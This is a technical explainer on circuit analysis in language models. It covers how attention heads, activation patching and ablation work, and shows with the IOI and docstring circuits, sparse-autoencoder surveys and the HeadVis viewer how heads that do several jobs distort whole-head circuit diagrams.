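# Circuit analysis with attention heads that do several jobs: errors from whole-head nodes and finer-grained alternatives

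## Background: heads, circuits and patching

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a language model does one specific task, such as ending a sentence with the right name. The analyst looks for the small part of the model's computation that accounts for most of its performance on that task, then describes what each piece does. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. The pieces are usually attention heads, units that copy information from some tokens (words or pieces of words) to others. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. The result is typically a diagram with a labeled box for each important head and arrows showing what feeds into what.

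Many attention heads do several unrelated jobs, but a circuit diagram that draws each head as one node gives it only one label. Where this causes errors depends on how heads compute and how analysts test them.

### What an attention head computes

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, holds one vector for each token position in its input. This vector starts out encoding only the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call these running sums the residual stream. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions.

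Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$ as it enters a layer. One head then computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $i$ is the position the head writes to, and $j$ runs over the positions it can read from: $i$ itself and everything before it. The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length (64 in GPT-2 small, against 768 for the residual stream). A large dot product between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ gives position $j$ a high score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and these weights are the head's attention pattern. The head averages the values with those weights, and the output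 matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to full width as $h_i$. Training sets all four $W$ matrices. (The formula omits bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling of $x$ before each layer.)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the four matrices act as two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q^T W_K$, the QK circuit, which sets where the head attends. $W_O$ and $W_V$ matter only through $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes when it attends to a position.

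They also argued for treating heads as separate units. Textbooks describe an attention layer as stacking the outputs of its heads and multiplying the stack by one matrix. This is algebraically the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results, so the stream after the attention layer is $x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$. An experimenter can therefore replace one term of the sum and leave the other heads in the layer untouched. Because later layers read the whole sum, a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 3 wrote.

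### Circuits as graphs

A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever one component can read another's output through the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for most of some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the definition that most later work follows in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They noted that it was coarser than an earlier definition from research on vision models, where the nodes were features (meaningful directions in an activation vector) rather than whole components.

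Researchers can choose how finely to divide a model into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) made this choice an explicit step of the standard workflow. Researchers first pick a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, then set the granularity of the nodes, and then remove everything that doesn't matter for the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the last step. The options it lists for granularity include whole heads and MLPs, separate queries, keys and values, single neurons, and a separate node for each token position.

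Whole heads and MLP blocks became the usual nodes in circuit analysis, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still describes them as typical. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits at this level from models with 234 to 1,188 such components, as well as much finer circuits of individual MLP neurons.

### The IOI task

One of Li and Subramani's six tasks comes from Wang and colleagues' original study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given

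*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Four positions in the prompt have standard names: IO for "Mary", S1 and S2 for the first and second "John" (the subject), and END for the final "to". The token right after S1, here "went", is S1+1.

The usual measure of success is the logit difference. A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before conversion to a probability, and

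$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}).$$

Across 100,000 IOI prompts, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the other name. Raising both names' logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure helps researchers studying IOI exclude parts of the model that only predict that some name comes next.

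### Ablation and patching

To test whether a head matters, an analyst overwrites its output and measures how the logit difference changes. There are three common choices for the replacement output.

- **Zero ablation** sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant.
- **Mean ablation** substitutes the head's average output over some reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues did not average over IOI prompts, because every IOI prompt repeats a name and the average would preserve that fact. They used prompts with three unrelated names instead, and averaged within each template so as to keep the grammar.
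- **Resample ablation** substitutes the head's output on a different prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred it, on the argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states that no real input produces.

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching. It needs a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a matched corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. For IOI, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then ran the model three times: on the clean prompt, storing all internal values; on the corrupted prompt; and on the corrupted prompt again with one head's output restored to its stored clean value. They scored the head by the share of the lost logit difference that came back:

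$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the part is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two are not symmetric. If the answer depends on heads A and B together, denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. IOI contains an example of the second case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference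 fell by only 5% because other heads took over.

The corrupted prompt matters just as much, because patching can only detect parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping which name is repeated reveals heads that track the repetition. A head that only detects that two names are present has nearly the same output in both runs, so it scores near zero even if it is important. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes when exploring and broad ones, such as new names throughout, when confirming a finished circuit.

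An alternative to the logit difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's entire output distribution before and after an intervention. With $P$ the original distribution over next tokens $t$ and $Q$ the altered one,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only if the two are identical. It catches changes that a two-name comparison misses, at the price of also registering a lot of variation that has nothing to do with the task.

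### Path patching and the 26 heads

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. The experimenter chooses a sending head and a receiver, which can be the final logits or just the query, key or value input of a later head. The experimenter then runs the original prompt with the sender's output swapped for its value on another prompt, and records what would reach the receiver. Every other head is frozen at its original output, so the change can't reach the receiver through them. In a second run on the original prompt, the experimenter replaces only that input to the receiver with the recorded value and measures the logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*,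 later extended the method to any set of paths through a network, which allows strictly more specific claims than a list of nodes does.

With this tool Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Three heads turned out to push the output directly towards the right name. Four earlier heads shaped the *queries* of those three, and further heads supplied the *values* of the four, and so on down. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes (9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero):

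| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What Wang and colleagues say it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attending to S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At S1+1, attending to S1 | Copies information about the name one position along |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attending to S1+1 | Gives the same signal as the duplicate-token heads by another route |
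| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attending to S2 | Steers the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attending to IO | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, attending to names | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At END, attending to various names | Takes over copying if the name movers are knocked out |

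In the example sentence, the duplicate-token and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final "to", where it keeps the name movers from attending to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead.

The evidence behind the labels is uneven. It is good for the name movers, which give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The role of the induction heads is less well explained. In other settings, induction heads continue repeated text. After A has been followed by B, they predict B the next time A appears. In the IOI circuit, their output instead works as a pointer to an earlier position, and Wang and colleagues did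 not establish how.

To check the whole circuit, they mean-ablated every head–position pair outside it, where a pair is one head at one token position. The circuit keeps only 1.1% of these pairs, so the test was finer-grained than a list of 26 heads suggests. The remaining circuit had a logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. This closeness between circuit and model is called faithfulness. The 87% depends on the test as much as on the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the score changed with the type of ablation and with whether edges or nodes were ablated, and one version scored well over 100%. Whether a score above 100% is good depends on what faithfulness is for, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses two measures, one that rewards task performance and one that penalises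 any departure from the full model's behaviour.

### Heads with several roles

A polysemantic head has two or more unrelated roles, where a role is one function that the head performs on some class of inputs or at some token positions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. Earlier work on how the model breaks lines had identified a head that attends from one newline to the previous one and helps compute the width of the line. On ordinary text, the same head also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokeniser splits the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" when it splits "interpretability".

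An analyst studying line breaks would label this head "line width" in a circuit diagram, while one who started from prompts about dates would label it "joins up years". Each label is right for its own prompts, but neither diagram shows the head's other roles. Ablating the whole head removes all three roles at once. On text that contains both line breaks and years, the first analyst will therefore attribute damage to the loss of line-width information when part of it comes from the head no longer joining up years.

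A head with several roles can write the result of each along its own direction, because its output can vary in many directions (up to 64 in GPT-2 small). Later layers can then distinguish the results from this head's output alone. A single MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. This situation, in which features share units or dimensions, is called superposition. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether their line-width head writes its results along separate directions.

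Attention heads that do several jobs are not rare. The 2023 paper *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* had already described a circuit with a head that does different things in different parts of one prompt. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small, the model in which the IOI circuit was found, do at least two tasks.

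## Checking whether a head has more than one role

While tracing the docstring circuit in 2023, researchers came across a head that appeared in their diagram at two different tokens and seemed to do something different at each. They settled whether it had more than one role by using prompts only six tokens long.

### The docstring circuit

The model is a toy with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs, trained on a mix of English text and Python code. A docstring is a note inside a Python function that documents it. In one common style, each argument has its own line, which starts with ":param" followed by the argument's name. Suppose the function's definition lists the arguments "load, size, files, last", and the docstring has already covered "load" and "size". The next line begins with ":param", and the model should continue with "files". The names are random words, so the model has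 to get their order from the definition. It succeeds about 75% of the time.

A model could pick the right name without matching any names. It could count docstring lines and pick the third argument, or rule out the names the docstring has already used. To isolate name matching, the researchers added more arguments to the definition so that both shortcuts led to wrong answers. On these harder prompts, the model picks the right name 56% of the time, against 17% by chance.

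They then corrupted three things in turn: the answer in the definition, the names before it in the definition, and the names in the docstring. For each corruption they patched every head's output at every position. Name matching came out as four steps:

1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends back to "size" and copies it to the comma.
2. At "files" in the definition, head 2.0 attends to that comma and copies the information along. The position of "files" now records that "size" came just before it.
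3. At the final "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring, because "size" is the word that followed the previous "param". It copies "size" to the final position.
4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use that copy to find the argument that comes after "size". They put about twice as much attention on "files" as on the other arguments, and copy it to the output.

In step 1, head 1.4 acts as a fuzzy previous-token head, spreading its attention over the last few tokens, and in step 3 it acts as an induction head. The researchers noticed both roles because they patched by position. Corrupting the definition made the head's output matter at the comma, and corrupting the docstring made it matter at the final "param". A single score for the whole head would have merged the two effects.

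This still left open the possibility that head 1.4 was somehow doing induction in both places. So the researchers wrote short prompts consisting of a start token, a token X, three different words A, B and C, and then X again. From the second X, a pure induction head would attend to A, the word that followed the first X. A pure previous-token head would attend to C. Head 1.4 did either, depending on the choice of X:

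| Token used as X | Where head 1.4 attends from the second X |
|---|---|
| "param", or a newline with six spaces | A, as an induction head would |
| A comma | The comma itself and the few tokens before it |
| An equals sign | Much the same, with less attention to the sign itself |
| Most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil" | The start token only |

The researchers interpret the last row as showing that the head is inactive. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it attends to at least one token even when it has nothing to copy.

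Even the choice of X does not fully determine the head's behaviour. When the researchers replaced the word before the second comma with an equals sign, head 1.4 seemed to switch from previous-token attention to induction. They suspected that this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=...". The description "previous-token at commas, induction at 'param'" is therefore too simple, and it covers only the tokens tested.

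As a final check on the circuit, they resample-ablated everything except eight heads. The remaining circuit chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Adding one more head raised this to 48%, and two more raised it to 58%. Meanwhile, removing two unhelpful heads from the full model raised *its* score to 72%, so 56% is not really a ceiling. None of these figures bears on the two roles of head 1.4, because the test kept each of the eight heads whole at every position. It would have returned 42% whatever label the head carried. (Conmy and colleagues later reused the task to test ACDC.)

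### Head 1.4 on ordinary text

In a follow-up the same year, researchers studied what head 1.4 does outside docstrings. They drew 5,000 prompts at random from the model's training data and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern, where each row holds the weights for one destination token. They wrote rules for a few simple behaviours, assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern, and labelled the rest unknown.

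Attending to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and "unknown". At newlines followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fit none of the rules, but the researchers believed that in most of these rows the head was attending to an earlier newline with deeper indentation, a behaviour they had not written a rule for. A classifier like this can detect only the roles on its list, so researchers also need to read the rows it leaves unclassified.

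An attention pattern doesn't show whether a behaviour matters to the model's predictions. The researchers therefore built a set of prompts for each of three behaviours and, at one position, redirected all of head 1.4's attention to the start token. This disrupts the model less than zeroing the head's output, because the head often attends to the start token anyway.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Mean probability of the right token, before and after |
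|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions in the same prompts made little difference (under 5 percentage points of probability on the induction prompts), so the damage came from losing a specific behaviour at a specific token. In the third row, the right token was usually still the top prediction even though its probability fell by more than half, so that role would have looked minor if measured by accuracy alone.

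This is good evidence that one head has at least three behaviours that the model uses. It doesn't show how much each one matters on ordinary text, since the researchers designed the prompts to bring the behaviours out. They also tried to work out how the head implements these behaviours, but made no real progress.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Checking one head this thoroughly takes a lot of work, and GPT-2 small has 144. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, presents a quicker way to go through all of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of feature directions and expresses each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise. For example, one is active where "board" should come next because the same phrase appeared earlier.

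They trained one SAE per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, joined end to end. They took these outputs before multiplication by $W_O$, while each head still has its own block of 64 numbers. A feature direction $d_i$ therefore has 768 entries in 12 blocks, and the block $d_{i,k}$ is the part of the feature that comes from head $k$. The lengths of the blocks give a score for how much head $k$ contributes to feature $i$:

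$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Weight-based head attribution scores each attention head's share of a feature. If a feature were spread evenly over the layer, every head would score 0.08. Head 7.9 scores 0.49 on one layer 7 feature, so that feature belongs largely to that head. By contrast, no head scores above 0.18 on a layer 2 feature for text that follows the name "Dave".

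For each head, an annotator examined the ten highest-scoring features, looking at the passages that activate them, the earlier tokens that contribute to them and the output tokens they promote, and then judged whether the features had something in common. The method recovered several known heads, mostly without the annotator knowing beforehand which heads other researchers had studied. All ten features of head 6.9 concern induction, and all ten of head 4.11 concern the previous token, which matches these heads' roles in the IOI circuit. Head 7.9 is an S-inhibition head in that circuit, but eight of its ten features concern phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "just because" and "for which".

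The paper puts the share of polysemantic heads at about 90%, but the table in its appendix has 81.9% in the row marked "polysemantic". Both figures come from the same counts:

| Annotator's verdict on a head's ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Everything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% figure includes every head outside the top row (130 of 144), while the 81.9% figure includes only the bottom row. A head with two groups of features has two roles, so the four such heads are also polysemantic, which raises the share to 85%. If a single stray feature is enough to make a head polysemantic, the eight heads with one or two stray features count too, and the share is 90%.

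Kissane and colleagues call their result a lower bound, arguing that one unrelated feature disproves a single role while ten related features only weakly support it. The support is indeed weak, because ten is a small sample and a common role can crowd out a rare one. But the annotator can also err in the other direction, by splitting one role into several. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic or context of a passage and promote words that fit it. The annotator marked the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues concede that "context head" might be a fair description of a single role.

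SAEs make this kind of over-splitting more likely. Each feature is one direction, so an SAE has to split a broad job, such as copying the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, into many features, roughly one per copied token. The annotator can recognize these as one job when the pattern is as obvious as induction, but could easily miss a subtler one. The survey therefore gives a good rough estimate, but the abstract's "at least 90%" is too strong. The researchers did confirm two roles for one head, 10.2, by ablation, without relying on SAEs.

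Later work has also described the number differently. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites a 2024 report, apparently this survey, for "failed interpretation attempts" on more than 90% of GPT-2's heads. That would be a different finding, because the annotator could often name several roles for a head and counted it as polysemantic for that reason.

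A census of a larger model also found mixed heads, though it mostly measured where heads look rather than what jobs they do. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, ran Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and sorted the attention of its 1,024 heads into twelve operations, such as reading the previous token or an earlier copy of the current one. For the median head, the most frequent operation accounted for only 23% of its attention, excluding attention sinks such as the start token. Oskin classed 1,005 of the heads as diffuse, but this is not a count of heads with several roles, because one job can involve looking in many places. A head that finds the subject of a verb would look two tokens back in one sentence and twenty in the next, and the census would count these as different operations. When Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families,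 191 heads came out as almost purely local readers.

### HeadVis and the line-width head

SAE features show what a head writes, but not why it attends where it does. HeadVis, a viewer Anthropic published in May 2026, covers both. Its developers used it on the line-width head of Claude Haiku 3.5, which *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) had first studied for its part in breaking lines. Heads in the layer below help it by counting characters.

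Luger and colleagues began by reading examples of the head's attention across a broad sample of text. That was enough to reveal the other two behaviours, joining up split years and joining up split words, and few examples fell outside the three. But tokens that look different to a person can produce almost the same vectors inside a head, in which case three apparent behaviours might really be one. So they followed up with a quick check of the head's internal activations:

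1. They collected the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest. In each pair, the head attends from token $i$ to token $j$.
2. For each pair they recorded the query $q_i$, the key $k_j$ and the output that the pair produces, $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$.
3. They ran a principal component analysis (PCA) on the queries, another on the keys and a third on the outputs. PCA finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that a person can plot the vectors in two or three dimensions.
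4. They coloured each point by behaviour, using simple rules about the tokens (for a year, the key is "1" and the query is the three-digit number right after it), and looked for clusters.

All three plots showed separate clusters for years, split words and newlines. Together with the examples, this made the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

The clusters are only a hint, because PCA picks out the directions with the most variation, and the head may not use those directions. The attention score depends only on the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. If two groups of queries differ only in a direction along which the keys are all zero, the plot can show two clusters even though the difference has no effect on where the head attends. Two behaviours may also differ in a direction with so little variation that PCA drops it, and the plot then shows a single cloud. Because the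 sample consists of the strongest pairs, it will also contain few examples of any role that produces only small outputs.

When there are no clusters, comparing features through a head's key matrix can help, as it did for another head in the same model. Earlier work had described this head as the one that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question. In HeadVis, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix mapped close to it. They found features that mark relevant content in other kinds of text. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them similarly. When the researchers did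 the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the feature's closest neighbours were all about years.

This comparison is more informative than the PCA because it uses the head's own weights to decide which inputs count as similar. The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general role, which is to find the content the model is about to repeat or refer to. They aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and their description of the role is too loose to test against new examples.

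Token patterns can also suggest an extra role that isn't there. A third head attends from a place name to something that doesn't belong with it. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was in another, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98% of the time. In one passage, the same head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an ordinary "a", which looks like a second role if judged by tokens alone. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the position of that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head was still reacting to a mismatch between countries.

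Changing the input, as in that experiment, can also correct the description of a role that seems well understood. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the line-width head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. It had seemed to join up the tokens of every year in that range, since the tokeniser splits them all the same way. Neither the examples nor the feature analysis had shown a cutoff.

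As a real test, they proposed that future work build three separate heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. The first step of the procedure, reading examples, is now easy on open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. The open-source version doesn't let users enter new text, so experiments like the one with years require running the model separately.

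### Several roles without superposition

A head with several roles need not be a case of superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out, because it can write each result along its own direction. Suppose it writes two results along directions $u$ and $w$, in amounts $a$ and $b$. Its output is

$$h = a\,u + b\,w.$$

If $u$ and $w$ are not parallel, there is a vector $r$ with $r \cdot u = 1$ and $r \cdot w = 0$. A later component that reads along $r$ gets $r \cdot h = a$, whatever $b$ is, so it can recover the first result from this head alone. An MLP neuron would instead output $(a + b)\,u$, and no later component could separate $a$ from $b$ without information from other neurons.

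A head can nevertheless have several roles *and* take part in superposition, if a single role is also spread over several heads. Splitting a head is enough to separate its roles if they occupy separate directions, but splitting heads one at a time will never show the whole of a role that is spread across them. Kissane's survey also misses such roles, because it deliberately picked features that rely mostly on one head.

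Some evidence suggests that this spreading across heads is common. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer out of simple features, each of which could use a weighted mix of several heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. To reach the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and those features were harder to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention* used a different decomposition and found that about 25% of its learned units used more than one head.

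Neither result is conclusive. Models often have several heads that do nearly the same thing, such as the four induction heads in the IOI circuit. A feature that can use all of them will outperform one limited to a single head, even if each head is fully interpretable on its own. Jermyn and colleagues call their comparison only a moderate update towards superposition. About a year later, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

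### Whether larger models have more polysemantic heads

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that polysemanticity "appears to increase with model scale" because larger models pack more functions into each head. If so, whole-head circuits would be least reliable in the largest models, which people most want to understand. But the review cites no measurement for the claim. The only attention-head study it cites in that passage is the follow-up on head 1.4, which covers one head in one four-layer model and does not address the effect of model size.

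*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) has the best available comparison, and it suggests the opposite. The paper infers what heads do from their weights, without running the model on any text. It multiplies a head's OV circuit by the model's input and output vocabulary matrices to score, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head promotes one token when it reads the other. It then tests each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. A head counts as implementing a relation if the right answer is among its top few tokens for at least 15% of the known pairs. The paper also counts heads that suppress the right answer.

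The weights predicted behaviour well. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads linked to capitals cut accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95%. The method also found additional functions in every previously identified head that was checked, including the name movers of the IOI circuit.

The 20 relations fall into four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. Among heads with at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was:

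| Model | Heads with relations from several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl (1.5 billion parameters) | 38% |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva read this as a general decline with model size, and suggest that the architecture of Llama-3.1 8B may explain why it is an exception. But the share declines only between model families, which also differ in training data, vocabulary and design. In the table's two comparisons within a family, the share is the same at both sizes, even though Llama-3.1 70B is almost nine times as large as the 8B model.

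The fixed list of relations may also make heads in larger models look more specialised than they are. GPT-2 xl has 1,200 heads and Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120, so any two of the 20 relations are less likely to share a head in the larger model, even if its heads do other jobs that are not on the list. The method examines only what a head writes, in terms of single tokens, so it would miss the difference between the roles of head 1.4, which depends on where the head attends.

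There is no good evidence that attention heads become more polysemantic as models get larger, and only weak evidence that they become less so. The other surveys can't settle the question because they used different methods on different models. Kissane and colleagues grouped features by meaning in one small model, and Oskin sorted attention by position in one larger model. Answering the question would require running the same check, with the same rules for what counts as a separate role, on several sizes of one model family.

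## Reading an ablation of a head with several roles

Ablating a head and measuring the change in the logit difference gives a single number. If the head has several roles, that number combines their effects, and a role that raises the logit difference can cancel one that lowers it. As Kadem and Zheng point out, ablating such a head can show that it matters without showing which of its functions matters.

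### The effect as a sum over roles

Suppose a head has $n$ roles, and each adds its own vector to the head's output at a given position:

$$h = b + r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

Here $b$ is the same on every prompt, and a role that is inactive on a prompt adds zero. This is a reasonable assumption. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* similarly approximates the output of a whole attention layer as a constant plus a weighted sum of feature directions. In those terms, a role would be a group of related features. In GPT-2 small, replacing the real output with this approximation kept 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, depending on the layer.

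Let $E_k$ be the fall in the logit difference when an experimenter removes only role $k$. Removing the whole head then has the effect

$$E = E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n + I$$

where the interaction $I$ is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. The equation is true by definition, so it is only informative if $I$ is small. Interactions arise because later parts of the model respond nonlinearly to what the head writes. For example, two roles may both steer a later head towards "Mary", with either one enough by itself. Removing one role then does nothing, while removing both does a lot. When a head acts directly on the logits, its roles come close to adding up, because only the final layer normalisation comes in between.

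The following numbers are invented, with a constant part that has no effect:

| Invented head | Role A alone | Role B alone | Interaction | Whole-head ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2.0 | −1.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Q | +2.0 | 0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| R | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Head P has two large effects, but an analyst who keeps only heads that score above 1.0 would discard it. Heads Q, R and S get the same score even though Q has one role that matters, R has two, and S has two that can substitute for each other.

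Negative effects like the one in head P occur in real models. *Copy Suppression* describes how head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers a token's score when earlier layers predict that token and it has already appeared in the text. This explains why studies of narrow tasks had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer. Head 10.7 has one main role, so it shows a harmful effect but not cancellation. Head 1.2 in the docstring model is closer to a case of cancellation because it has small effects of opposite sign at different token positions.

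Averaging over prompts can also cause cancellation. If role A adds 2.0 on half the prompts and role B subtracts 2.0 on the other half, the average effect is zero. Plotting the effect for each prompt would show two groups, because the roles are active on different prompts. If both roles are active on every prompt, as in head P, the plot would show a single group around +0.5.

An experimenter can sometimes separate roles by disabling only part of what a head does. Head 0.5 in the docstring model looks like a duplicate-token head, and patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1. Researchers then forced the head to attend only to the current token at every position, so that it could no longer move information between tokens. This lowered the logit difference by less than 0.1. Nearly all of the head's effect therefore came from re-encoding the current token rather than from detecting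 duplicates.

### How the type of ablation changes the sum

Zero ablation removes the constant part $b$ and every role that is active on the prompt. Mean ablation keeps the average of each role. Resample ablation removes only the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts:

$$h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}} = \sum_k \left( r_k^{\text{clean}} - r_k^{\text{corr}} \right).$$

The constant part cancels, and so does any role that writes the same vector on both prompts. A role that uses only information the two prompts share therefore has no measured effect, however much the model depends on it.

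This happened twice in the docstring study. The main experiments corrupted only the argument names. For head 1.4 to find "size" in the docstring, some head in the layer below has to record there that the previous word was "param". That record doesn't depend on the names, so it was much the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and the experiments didn't detect the head that wrote it. The researchers knew that induction needs such a head, so they ran a further experiment that replaced "param" itself. They identified head 0.2, though with less confidence than the rest of the circuit. The choice of replacement also mattered. At one point they had swapped "param" for "arg" without realising that the model treats "param" specially.

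The other case is head 0.4. Both "load" and "size" follow a "param" in the docstring, but head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the later one. Head 0.4 provides the position information behind this preference. Its attention scores are roughly constant, so the share of attention that goes to the start token shrinks as the prompt gets longer, and this share indicates how far along a word is. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two words reversed head 1.4's preference. Swapping the position information in the model's input, which the researchers had expected to be the source, barely changed it. Since none of the three corruptions moved any words, patching could not detect head 0.4 either.

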